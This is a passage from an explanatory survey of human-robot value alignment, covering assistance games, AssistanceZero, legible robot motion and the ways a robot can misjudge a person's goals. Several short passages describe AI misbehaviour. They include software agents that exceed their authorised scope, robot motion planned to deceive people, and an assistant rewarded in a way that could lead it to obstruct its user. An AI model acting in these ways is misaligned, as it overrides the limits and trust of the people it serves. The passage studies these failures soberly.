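Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the ideal teacher with a more human one. They kept noisy rationality but changed what the person is noisily rational about:

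*P*(her action | state, robot's belief, robot's action, θ) ∝ exp(β × *Q*)

Here *Q* is the highest total reward that the team can expect after her action, given θ and what the robot currently believes. In ordinary inverse planning, the value of taking the spaghetti first depends only on how quickly it leads to pasta. *Q* also includes how much better the robot will help after learning from her choice. She teaches only when it helps the team, so if the robot already knows that the meal is pasta, she has no reason to delay the water.

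The robot puts this likelihood into Bayes' rule. But the calculation is circular, because how much the robot learns from an action depends on how it interprets the action, and the right interpretation depends on which actions a person who is teaching would choose. Fisac and colleagues look for mutually consistent ways for the person to act and the robot to interpret, and calculate both backwards from the end of the task.

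Their example is a kitchen called ChefWorld, in which a person wants soup and the robot initially believes she wants salad. Both meals need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. The person cannot or will not name the meal, and at her second turn she waits. A robot that reads her actions literally learns too little from this, because it assumes she is acting as if the robot already knew the recipe. A robot that expects her to teach it sees the same actions, reasons that she would have added the spinach if she wanted salad, and switches to soup.

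In a version with four recipes, the two approaches led to the right meal this often:

| How reliably the person chooses | She acts as if alone, and the robot assumes so | She teaches, and the robot expects it |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

A fairly careless teacher (β = 2.5) therefore did about as well as a perfect performer who ignored the robot. But the simulated person behaved exactly as the robot's model predicted, which no real cook will do.

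The model also assumes that the person knows what the robot believes, perhaps from how it has behaved. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and have the person estimate the robot's belief instead. Their method generates many guesses about that belief, gives more weight to those that would explain the robot's latest action, and repeats this at every step. They report better results than three other methods in two test scenarios. However, the robot's own part of the calculation still uses its actual belief, not the person's estimate, on the grounds that the two will eventually match. They may not match early in a task, when teaching is most useful.

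### AssistanceZero

These examples have only a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tests a software assistant in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. The pair builds a house, but only the person sees the plan. They score one point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and lose one for each mistake. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

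The list of possible houses is too long for any program to check one at a time, so AssistanceZero uses a neural network that predicts which kind of block belongs at each position in the grid. The same network also predicts the person's next action, proposes actions for the assistant and estimates how well the rest of the game will go. During training, a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves before choosing one. The assistant can start on jobs that nearly every house needs, such as digging the foundation, and leave the decorations until the person's plan is clearer.

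Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard method that learns directly from the score. Its assistant built almost nothing. Most blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lost it points, so it learnt to avoid placing blocks. Adjustments to the method raised its share of the house only to about 7%. In the same test, AssistanceZero built 27% and reduced the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158, and the two finished more of the house. One adjustment to PPO rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

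They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like commercial software. The first predicted a person's next action and took it when confident, much like code autocomplete. The second was trained the same way and then learnt to imitate a human expert helping somebody build, a step called supervised fine-tuning. A simulated person needed 245 actions alone, 240 with the first assistant, 241 with the second and 179 with AssistanceZero.

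Sixteen people also took part in a study, each building a house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They rated the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 on a five-point scale of helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to correction. If it had built a wall too high and someone broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

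This is the best evidence so far that an assistance game can produce something people find useful, but it is weaker evidence that assistance games are better than the usual way of training chatbots. A later stage of that method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the system's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. The study did not compare its assistant with one trained this way, because it is hard to judge a single step to the left or a single block on its own. Participants also copied a visible plan, so they did not have to decide what they wanted, and the assistant did not have to handle physical objects.

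### What the game takes for granted

In a kitchen, the assumption most likely to fail is that people choose their actions to teach the robot their goal. Suppose the robot expects a cook making pasta to show it the spaghetti first, so it puts the probability that she starts with the pot at 0.1 instead of 0.6. If she does start with the pot, the probability of soup rises to 0.76 and the probability of pasta falls to 0.19. That conclusion is right if she is teaching. If she was only getting the water on, the robot has counted evidence for pasta as evidence against it, and it would have done better to read her actions literally.

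Some evidence suggests that people adapt to a partner. *Addressing joint action challenges in HRI* (Belhassein, Fernández-Castro and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies in which people exaggerated their movements to make them easier for a partner to understand. Fisac and colleagues rely on psychological experiments in which teachers and learners reason about each other. But those participants knew what kind of partner they had. A person working with a robot has to guess what it notices, and may show it the label on a packet when it can only recognise the shape.

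AssistanceZero doesn't require settling this in theory, because its simulated person is based partly on records of real players. Simulations that chose nearly optimal actions predicted people poorly, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes when people had finished 25%. Simulations that only imitated five recorded players were too slow, and the most useful ones combined imitation with some planning. The assistants trained with the near-optimal simulations did worst when Laidlaw and colleagues tested them with other simulations. A kitchen robot could use the same approach to learn whether its owner teaches, but only if it had recordings to learn from.

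The common reward is also an assumption, and the players never negotiate it. The game covers the arrangement described in the first section, in which the person chooses the goal and the robot adopts it. The robot can't propose salad as a better aim, because the moves in the game can only reveal what the person already wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in economics an employee has desires of his own, whereas in their model the only obstacle is that the robot doesn't know the reward. Their model suits a robot with no other stake in the outcome, but not one that has promised a guest to leave out the salt. They leave games with several people who want different things to future work.

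θ also stays fixed throughout the game, and the person knows it from the start. The cook who finds out how thick she likes her soup by tasting it has no place in the basic model. An engineer could let θ stand for something deeper, such as her taste in general, so that a change from soup to salad became a new way to satisfy the same θ. But she may not know that either.

Solving the game now takes less computation, though not so little that the objection goes away. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the problem to one imaginary coordinator who instructs both players. Since the coordinator can't see θ, it has to tell the person what to do for every possible value of θ. With five possible actions and three meals, there are 5³ = 125 such sets of instructions for a single step, and with ten meals there are almost ten million. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized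 Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the person knows θ. Their method also works with people who choose imperfectly, and the simulated people in their larger problems still taught the robot.

The remaining problem of planning under uncertainty is still hard, and AssistanceZero solves it only approximately. It also simplifies the problem by finding a good assistant for one fixed model of the person, without working out how she should teach. Real partners could not carry out the coordinator's instructions anyway, and they may settle on different conventions. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who wants a red or a blue object and has a red and a blue button. Pressing the red button to ask for the blue object would work, as long as both partners understood it that way. People would avoid this by choosing the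 obvious pairing, but much of what happens in a kitchen has no obvious pairing.

### Motion that shows where it is going

The robot can make its own goal easier to read in much the same way. When the robot reaches across the counter, the cook uses inverse planning to work out from the arm's movement which object it is reaching for.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish two properties that engineers had often run together. Motion is predictable if it is what an observer would expect when she already knows the goal. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out. Their formulas are:

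Predictability(path) ∝ exp(−cost of the path)

Legibility(path) = ∫ *P*(goal | path up to time *t*) × *f*(*t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

The first again uses noisy rationality, so the most efficient path to the known goal is the most expected. The second is a weighted average, over the whole movement, of the probability that the observer gives to the robot's real goal at each moment. The weight *f*(*t*) is largest at the beginning, because a movement that reveals its goal only at the end is of little use to the observer.

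For example, suppose a colander and a salad bowl stand 30 centimetres apart, and the robot's hand starts 60 centimetres in front of the midpoint between them. For simplicity, suppose the cost is one unit for every 10 centimetres the hand travels. If the hand goes straight to the colander on the left, halfway there it is about 31 centimetres from the colander and 37.5 from the bowl, and the observer's model gives the colander a probability of 0.66. If the hand instead swings out so that, at the same distance forward, it is 10 centimetres further left than the colander, the probability is 0.86.

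The wider path is about 9 centimetres longer. A cook who already knew the robot was fetching the colander would find this path less than half as likely as the straight one, and she might wonder what the arm was avoiding. So the robot should exaggerate its motion while she is unsure of its goal and move directly once they have agreed on pasta. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that legible motion can conflict with predictable motion.

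Following the formula for legibility too far can make the robot's motion confusing. Swinging another 15 centimetres to the left would raise the probability at the halfway point to 0.91, but make the path nearly 50% longer than the straight one. A real observer might think the robot was reaching for something else, or had broken down. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limit how surprising the path can be. In their tests with people new to the robot, exaggeration within the limit made its goal significantly easier to tell. When the exaggeration went beyond the limit, people became confused and significantly less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

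Legible motion also seems to help when people and robots work together. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reports that legible and predictable motion improved performance in a physical collaboration, and that people found the work more fluent and trusted the robot more. According to Belhassein and colleagues, people worked more fluently with legible motion than with motion that only matched their expectations or only got the hand to the object. One would expect this if the partner has to act before the robot finishes moving.

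An exaggerated reach may be clear from one side of the counter and ambiguous from the other, and it is harder to plan quickly in a cluttered kitchen than in a laboratory. Dragan and Srinivasa say that planning such motion in real time in complex situations remains a challenge. Robots can also use simpler signals. Belhassein and colleagues describe Spencer, a service robot that looks in the direction it is about to move, and another project that projected arrows and a simplified map to show where a robot was going. These signals are easier to produce than a carefully shaped path, but the person has to learn what they mean.

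A legible reach shows which object is the robot's target, but only indirectly why. In this kitchen that may be enough, because when the robot clearly sets off towards the colander, the cook can tell it has inferred that she is making pasta, and if she isn't, she can stop it before it gets there. But she would have trouble telling from the arm's movement how the robot weighs speed against a tidy kitchen. Dragan also extended the method to deception, where the robot chooses a path that suggests the wrong object, so people can trust a readable movement only as much as they trust the robot's designer.

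### Explanations one way, feedback the other

When a reward function has several parts, the robot can explain it in words. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) proposed that the robot explain its current estimate of what the person values, so that she can see where the estimate is still wrong. The paper also set out a plan to test which kinds of explanation people understand best.

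*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which both sides communicate. In a computer game, a person commands three robot scouts that have to cross a dangerous map of 20 by 20 tiles. The scouts can save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore more of the map or collect resources. The person receives percentages for how much each of these matters on the mission. The scouts have to infer these percentages, which are a reward function.

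In each round, every scout proposes a movement and gives its reason, and the person accepts or rejects each proposal. The scouts can propose only once per round, so she can't steer them by rejecting everything until they suggest what she wants. They have to learn enough from her answers to act sensibly on their own.

The scouts interpret her answers in two ways. First, they infer that the proposals she accepts probably fit her values better than those she rejects. Second, they assume that she is teaching them, so of the eight possible combinations of yes and no to three proposals, she is more likely to choose one that would move their estimate towards her actual values. If a kitchen robot offered to fetch the colander, toast some bread and wash the spinach, and she accepted only the colander, it would consider both what the colander is good for and why she turned down the other two.

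The scouts also give her explanations that show their current estimate of her values. They leave out what she has already heard and emphasise what has changed. She rates how satisfying each explanation is, and the system uses her ratings to choose later explanations.

Yuan, Gao and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three types of explanation. They measured how close the scouts' estimates came to participants' true values, how well participants thought the scouts had understood them, and how much they trusted the scouts. They conclude that the scouts could infer people's values during the game and make their estimates understandable. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) also interprets the results as evidence that both sides learnt. But some types of explanation helped people work with the scouts without making them feel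 better understood, so a person may keep correcting a robot that already has their values right.

The alignment is "bidirectional" only in the sense that information flows both ways. The person learns what the scouts think she values, and the scouts learn what she does value, but her percentages never change. The experimenters also gave her those percentages, which made them much easier to report than her own wishes.

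Later work looks at parts of this exchange. In the 2023 study, the robot makes recommendations and has to predict whether the person will follow them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) examines what a robot should tell someone before she demonstrates a correction. Its user study compares a robot that only asks for a demonstration, one that first acts out what it has learnt so far, and one that names the features it has not learnt properly. The researchers tested these with people because a simulation can't show whether real users can turn an explanation into a better demonstration. In the kitchen, the second robot would plate the pasta badly and let the cook work out what was wrong. The third would tell her that it doesn't know how much she cares about a clean stove, so that she could demonstrate this.

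### Does this add up to common ground?

When both sides make themselves readable, the robot can learn the person's goal and she can learn that it has done so, but they may still lack common ground. Suppose the cook takes the spaghetti and the robot makes a clear, wide reach for the colander. She sees the reach and understands that the robot has worked out what she is making. If the robot doesn't notice that she saw, it may still ask an unnecessary question, "Are you making pasta?", even though each is right about what the other thinks.

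The scout experiment measured how accurate the scouts' estimate was and how well understood people felt, but neither measure shows whether the two sides knew they agreed. As in conversation, the robot needs evidence that the cook noticed its signal, and the best evidence is often what she does next. If she sees the colander in the sink and keeps salting the water, she has probably accepted it, but if her back was turned, her silence isn't evidence that she did.

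Even then, they share only knowledge, and legible reaching alone cannot create a joint commitment. If the cook leaves the room because she sees that the robot knows about the pasta, she may be relying on it to watch the pot when it has committed only to fetching a colander. The robot could say "I'll call you when the water boils", so that she knows what she can leave to it.

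## How do inferred goals go wrong?

A robot can calculate correctly and still help with the wrong meal, because its belief about the person's goal also depends on which goals it considers, how it assumes people act, and what it sees the person do. Many wrong beliefs come from misspecification, a fault in the robot's assumptions such as a missing goal or a wrong model of how people choose. The cause of an error matters because watching the person for longer corrects some errors and makes others worse.

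| Cause | A case in the kitchen |
|---|---|
| The right goal is on the list but loses to another | The cook breaks spaghetti into a soup, and the robot puts out the colander |
| The right goal is missing from the list | She is preserving tomatoes, and the robot considers only soup, pasta and salad |
| The robot mistakes a step for the end, or the end for a step | She chops vegetables to get dinner made, and the robot concludes that she likes chopping. Or she kneads dough because she enjoys it, and the robot finishes it by machine |
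| The robot misjudges how people choose | She uses dried basil because she hasn't noticed the fresh bunch, and the robot concludes that she prefers dried |
| The goal has changed | The spaghetti turns out to be stale and she decides on salad, but the robot keeps the water boiling |
| Her words or habits do not reflect what she wants | She fills the big pot years after her children left home, and the robot cooks for five |

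These causes can combine. If the cook gives up on pasta and starts preserving tomatoes, her goal has changed to one that the robot doesn't consider.

### Losing to a likelier goal

The robot's error in the broken spaghetti case may not come from faulty assumptions. In the earlier example, the robot still gave soup a probability of about 0.03 after it saw the cook take the spaghetti. If that probability is accurate, about three in every hundred cooks who act this way are making soup, and the robot will guess wrong for all of them.

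*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) studied shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot with a joystick while the robot infers her goal and helps. It measured the share of time steps at which the robot's predicted goal matched the person's. Showing people the prediction raised that share significantly in both tasks, and the prediction changed less often. The inference program was the same with and without the display, so the improvement came from people adjusting their steering. If the right goal is among those the robot is considering, a person who can see that the robot favors another one can often correct it with a clearer movement.

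### The jar in the pot

A clearer movement won't help if the right goal isn't on the robot's list of possible goals. Suppose the cook has filled a pot with water and is preserving tomatoes, a goal the robot has never considered. She lowers a jar into the pot. The robot gives this action a probability of 0.02 if she is making soup, since the jar might hold stock, and 0.001 if she is making pasta or salad.

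| | Soup | Pasta | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after the pot | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Likelihood of lowering a jar | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Belief multiplied by likelihood | 0.0078 | 0.0006 | below 0.0001 |
| Belief after the jar | 0.93 | 0.07 | below 0.01 |

The products in the third row add up to about 0.0084, which is the probability the robot gave this action before it happened. Although the robot had considered the action less than 1% likely, seeing it made the robot 93% sure of soup.

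Both numbers are correct because they measure different things. Bayes' rule compares the goals on the list with one another, and soup explains the jar 20 times as well as pasta does. Dividing by 0.0084 makes the new beliefs add up to 1, but it also discards the information that every goal explained the jar poorly. If all three likelihoods had been a thousand times smaller, the robot would have been just as confident.

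More evidence makes this worse. If the cook lowers a second jar and the robot uses the same likelihoods, its belief in soup rises to 0.996, even though it gave the two actions a combined probability of about 1 in 6,400.

The robot's confidence also stops it from asking. Under the earlier penalties, guessing soup now carries an average penalty of only about 0.7, less than the penalty of 2 for asking a question, so the robot acts on its guess. It might tip chopped onions into the water she is using to seal her jars.

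A small probability for preserving would have prevented this. Suppose the robot had given it 2% just before the first jar, shared the rest among the three meals as before, and assumed a 0.3 probability that someone preserving tomatoes would lower a jar. Preserving would then have risen to about 0.42 and soup to only 0.54, so the robot would have asked. But if a goal's probability starts at zero, multiplying it by any likelihood leaves it at zero.

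Research on shared autonomy has often avoided this problem by assuming that the robot knows every possible goal in advance. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021) makes the same assumption, and its robot arm moves more directly towards a goal as its confidence in that goal rises. This design is reasonable when the only question is which shelf a cup belongs on, but in a kitchen it would make the robot act on its misplaced confidence that the goal is soup.

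### When a step looks like the end

A robot can correctly predict everything a person does and still be wrong about why they do it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an assistant watches. She would make the same choice whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them but wants to be healthy. The assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case, but look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

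They also show how harmful the confusion can be, with an example of three situations: an ordinary state, an unpleasant step, and a valuable end that the agent can reach only through that step. In a kitchen version with invented numbers, the cook loses 1 point for an hour of chopping and gains 20 for dinner, which lasts an hour, and nobody wants another dinner for the next 22 hours. A robot that understood this would chop, serve dinner and wait, gaining her 19 points every 24 hours, or about 0.8 an hour.

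Suppose the robot has noticed how often she chops, and so scores an hour of chopping as +1 instead of −1. By its scoring, chopping and then serving dinner earns 21 points every 24 hours, or about 0.88 an hour, while chopping without stopping earns 1 an hour. The robot therefore chops all day and never serves dinner, which is the worst thing it could do by her scoring.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their example, even slightly confusing means with ends leads to the worst possible result if the end is valuable enough and takes long enough to recur. They also show how a robot could learn this confusion. A standard way to learn a reward function is to ask people which of two short sequences of events they prefer. If people choose partly by what they expect to happen afterwards, the learned reward for a step will include the value of whatever it leads to.

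The proofs cover only this small example, and a cook would soon notice a robot that never stopped chopping. The result matters more for steps that look helpful. A robot that has seen its owner tidy before every party might keep tidying during the party. The opposite mistake, treating something a person enjoys as only a means to an end, is harder to notice. If a robot finishes the kneading for a cook, she still gets bread, and she may not think to tell it that she was enjoying the work.

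### Options she never considered

The basil example in the table is a kitchen version of one in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021). A shop sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared the two concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

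Noisy rationality does not prevent this error. The formula compares what a person did with what she could have done, so the robot needs a list of her goals and a list of her options, which Freedman and colleagues call the choice set.

One study tested what happens when a robot is wrong about the set of routes a person was choosing from. Simulated people demonstrated routes across small grids, where some squares contained lava. When the robot's set was too small but included the best route, the robot tended to become overconfident. When its set was too large, it tended to be underconfident. The typical error did not shift the robot's belief enough to change its behaviour. Errors in the two directions could cancel out on average if they were equally likely and the person would have chosen the same route from either set.

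The results were by far the worst when the person and the robot each believed some routes were available that the other did not, and only the robot believed the best route was. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst one for what she really wants among the routes the robot thinks she had, so the robot concludes that she wants the opposite.

In one of their tests, the simulated person had a realistic blind spot. She considered only routes that ended at the square marked as the goal, as people might when asked to show the way to a goal. She demonstrated a long route that crossed some lava because she never considered a different route that avoided it altogether. The robot assumed that she had rejected the safer route, formed a badly wrong belief about her reward function, and performed worse than it would have if it had known which routes she was considering.

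These tests used only simulated people, so they show how much damage such an error can do, but not how often people overlook things. People probably do so often in a kitchen. A cook cannot see what is behind the milk, and a robot that has catalogued the whole fridge may assume that she knows what is there.

### Can behaviour alone reveal what she wants?

If the robot has to know how people choose, perhaps it could learn that by watching them too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it cannot learn both from behaviour alone. Their argument goes as follows:

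1. What a person does depends on what she wants and on how she turns her wants into actions. They represent the wants as a reward function, *R*, and the rest as a "planner", *p*, which includes her skill, her biases and her mistakes. Her behaviour is *p*(*R*).
2. An observer sees only the behaviour. To make the task as easy as possible, they let the observer know exactly what she would do in every situation.
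3. For any reward function whatsoever, some planner would produce that behaviour. The behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.
4. Preferring the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor, does not help, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, she wants nothing and acts from a fixed routine. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, so she never makes a mistake.
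5. If we reverse both her wants and her planner, her behaviour stays the same and the explanation is hardly more complicated. A cook who wants a good dinner and plans fairly well acts just like one who wants a bad dinner and reliably works against her own aims.
6. The explanation that we would find sensible is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which mistakes people make and how badly.

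So neither the behaviour nor the behaviour combined with a taste for simplicity picks out what she wants.

The third premise is hard to dispute, because one can always define a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. The claims about simplicity are less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would output it. That length depends on the programming language, so they have to assume a reasonable one. They present the sixth premise as a conjecture and support it by pointing out how much detail a description of human biases needs.

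Watching the person in more situations helps with a milder problem, but it doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a robot can always explain behaviour perfectly by giving each action a reward equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Suppose the cook walks to the far tap because the near one is broken. A robot using this rule would conclude that she values the far tap, and would wrongly predict that she will keep using it once the near one works again. The paper cites a proof that watching a person in two sufficiently different environments can settle their rewards, up to a constant. But such results depend on an assumption about how the person chooses, which the observer lacks in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

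People infer each other's goals from behaviour every day. When a cook burns the toast, nearly everyone concludes that she wanted it brown and got distracted. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they define what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. One is noisy rationality with a positive β, which makes actions that serve a person's goal more likely than actions that don't. This excludes the possibility that the cook is working against herself. Another is a list of possible goals. If every goal on the list is a meal, it excludes the possibility that the cook wants nothing.

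This reply makes goal inference possible, but an engineer still has to choose the assumptions. Asking the cook also requires an assumption, because her answer is another piece of behaviour and helps only if the robot assumes that people mostly mean what they say. Ordinary assumptions can also lead to more than one answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

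### How wrong can the model of people be?

Any simple assumption about how people choose will be partly wrong, so it matters whether a small fault in the assumption leads to only a small error about what they want. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which faults the standard assumptions tolerate when the robot has unlimited data. A robot that assumes people always act optimally can be misled by any departure from optimality. A robot that assumes noisy rationality can tolerate much more. As long as the person takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often, the robot will learn a reward function that has the same best behaviour as the person's own.

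That guarantee is enough only if the robot can always do the best thing. Otherwise it has to choose between other options, such as rice now and pasta in an hour. To rank every alternative as the person would, the robot can be wrong only about β, her reliability in choosing.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how far the inferred reward function can be from the true one. On its scale, 0 means that the two rank all possible behaviour identically, and the maximum is 1. If the robot is even slightly wrong about the person's discount factor for later rewards, or about the effects of the person's actions, the distance cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider a very large error.

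The reason is a kind of bookkeeping that leaves behaviour unchanged. Give every situation *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), and each time the person moves from *s* to a new situation *s*′, add this to her reward:

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

For someone whose discount factor is γ, these additions cancel out over time, except for a fixed amount that depends on where she started, so she acts the same with or without them. If the robot uses a slightly different γ, each move leaves a remainder that doesn't cancel. Since Φ can be as large as we like, the remainder can outweigh what she cares about.

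Skalse and Abate conclude that people should use such methods cautiously. But their result concerns what a robot can guarantee for every possible reward function, and does not show that it would go so badly wrong with a typical cook's preferences. They note that restricting the possible reward functions may remove the problem, for example by allowing only rewards for a single change in the world. A wrong discount factor may then do no harm, because it no longer affects which behaviour is best. A goal such as "soup on the table" is close to that case, so a robot that picks a meal from a short list is safer in this respect than one that tries to learn how its owner weighs taste, speed and tidiness.

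*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors and that more accurate models reduce them. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model of behaviour from data instead of writing it by hand, but ran into significant practical difficulties.

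*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) examines one departure from the standard model, in which a person is still learning how to get what she wants. For example, a beginner's early attempts at a sauce reveal little about how she likes it. The paper proves that a robot can learn such a person's preferences under some conditions and that no guarantee is possible under others.

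*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) deals with the human ratings that developers use to train language models. Some earlier methods lower β for every answer to a question that tends to provoke bias. According to the paper, this also discounts ratings from people who avoided the bias. A kitchen robot would make the same mistake if it ignored everything a cook did in a hurry.

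*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which watching someone's choices cannot reveal a bias. A cook repeatedly chooses among several recipes, and a robot sees which one she picks but not how the food turns out. One recipe works half the time, but she remembers 40% of her failures as successes, so it seems to her to work 70% of the time. A second cook remembers accurately, and her recipe really does work 70% of the time. If their other recipes match in the same way, both cooks make the same choices with the same probabilities, and the robot can do no better than guess which one it is watching.

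The proof covers a bias that stays the same whatever the person believes, but confirmation bias grows with her confidence. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect confirmation bias by making a favourite option fail several times in a row, since a biased person will stick with it after an unbiased one would have given up. In a kitchen, the robot would have to spoil the soup repeatedly on purpose. A real robot has an easier option because it can usually see whether the soup has burnt, and the theorem applies only to an observer who cannot.

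### Goals that change, and signs that mislead

A robot that assumes a fixed goal gives too much weight to old evidence when the person changes her mind. After the cook took the spaghetti, the robot gave pasta a probability of 0.97 and salad less than 0.001. She then finds that the spaghetti is stale and takes out the salad bowl. Suppose she is 50 times as likely to take out the bowl if she is making salad as if she is making pasta or soup. The probability of salad rises to only about 4%, and the robot needs a second clue of the same strength to reach 67%. If the robot had allowed a 5% chance that she would switch to one of the other meals, the bowl alone would have raised the probability of salad to about 57%.

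A robot that allows for a change of goal will sometimes abandon the right goal because of a single odd action. People seem to accept this risk, since the model with a changeable goal fitted their judgements of the moving dots in Baker and colleagues' study better than the model with a fixed goal.

Sometimes the goal is stable but the person describes it badly. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared people's stated reasons for wanting help with what their choices showed. Predictions based on the stated reasons did worse than naive baselines. The effort of composing a message largely determined whether people wanted help, while its urgency had no predictive power. The study concerns writing software, but a cook may be no better at explaining when she wants a robot's help. She may tell it to help when she is rushed but actually want help with fiddly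 jobs.

The paper recommends relying on behaviour instead of asking people about their preferences. This works only if behaviour reflects what people want, and habits may not. Biechy and colleagues prove that someone with confirmation bias can settle permanently on a worse option because she keeps interpreting its failures as successes. If the cook stuck with a mediocre recipe for this reason, her loyalty would look like a strong preference. The big pot is a simpler case, because she began using it when she was cooking for five and kept the habit after that reason was gone.

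### When help changes the evidence

Once a robot acts on a wrong guess, it also changes what the person does next. Suppose the robot that misunderstood the jar is 93% sure of soup and leaves a chopped onion beside the pot. The cook had no use for an onion, but she fries it for her lunch because it is there. In the robot's model, people fry onions with probability 0.3 when making soup, 0.15 when making pasta and 0.01 when making salad, so the robot's belief in soup rises to 0.96.

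Those likelihoods apply to someone who fetched the onion herself. A person who finds one already chopped may use it whatever she is making. If she is equally likely to use it for every meal, her action is no evidence of her goal, and the robot's belief should stay at 0.93. To avoid this error, the robot has to estimate how likely her action was given both her goal and what the robot had just done.

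The cook might instead give way completely, putting the jars aside when she sees the onions and making soup. The robot's belief is now true, but only because the robot acted on it. If it records soup as what she wanted, it will start next week with a higher probability for soup, step in sooner, and leave her less time to show that she wants something else.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes how people choose content partly because of their existing interests, which that content then shapes. Repeated choices therefore do not necessarily show a fixed preference. The paper applies this to AI assistants, whose replies may influence what a user asks for next. It adds that the process does not always escalate, since other experiences can weaken it.

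There is good evidence that people adapt to the robot, which is the first half of the loop. Many of HERB's partners did so in the table-carrying experiments. When a partner changed direction, HERB took this as a sign that she was willing to adapt, and so avoided the second mistake of inferring that she had preferred that direction all along. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) extends this approach to a robot that clears a table while a person steers it. The robot estimates both her current goal and the probability that she will switch to the goal it indicates.

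People may also do less once they can see what a robot has inferred. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024) describes someone who stops moving the joystick because a display shows that the robot has inferred she wants the fork. A robot that still expected her to steer could misread the pause, so the researchers changed its model of the person to allow for the display's effect on her. Their results suggest this improved performance and people's opinion of the robot.

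These studies measure only parts of the loop. The table experiments counted how many people gave way, and *What Is My Robot Thinking?* recorded how often the robot's guess was right. Neither measured whether a robot becomes surer of a wrong goal because someone goes along with its help. To measure that, researchers would have to find out privately what each person wanted, let the robot act on a wrong guess, and track its belief as the person responded. The joystick study gives some reason to expect that many loops would break early, since people who could see a wrong guess corrected it. But they only had to push a joystick, whereas a cook may decide that eating soup is less trouble than explaining about the jars.

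### Misreading a goal or exceeding a limit

Reports in 2026 of software agents exceeding their authorised scope do not by themselves show that the agents misread their goals. Suppose someone asks an agent to repair a program and it changes files it had no permission to touch. It may have misunderstood how far its permission went, which would be an error of inference. It may instead have understood both the task and the limit, and exceeded the limit because its training rewarded finished work. Or the engineers may have set up its access wrongly, so that nothing marked the limit. The changed files look the same in each case, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead one to expect. Running the task again with the limit stated plainly would help to distinguish these explanations. If the agent then stays within its scope, it had probably misunderstood. If it still exceeds its scope,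 better goal inference would not have prevented the problem.

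## How can a wrong goal be noticed and corrected?

In a 2002 review of programs that recognise people's intentions in conversation, Blaylock wrote that many of them seemed to have no way to correct a wrong guess. They treated all their earlier interpretations as correct, so the most they could do after a mistake was probably to interpret the whole conversation again. Programs built on formal logic, such as Kautz's, could withdraw a conclusion when new evidence contradicted it, but most working language systems used rules of thumb instead. Blaylock thought wrong inferences were inevitable and that designers had to plan for them.

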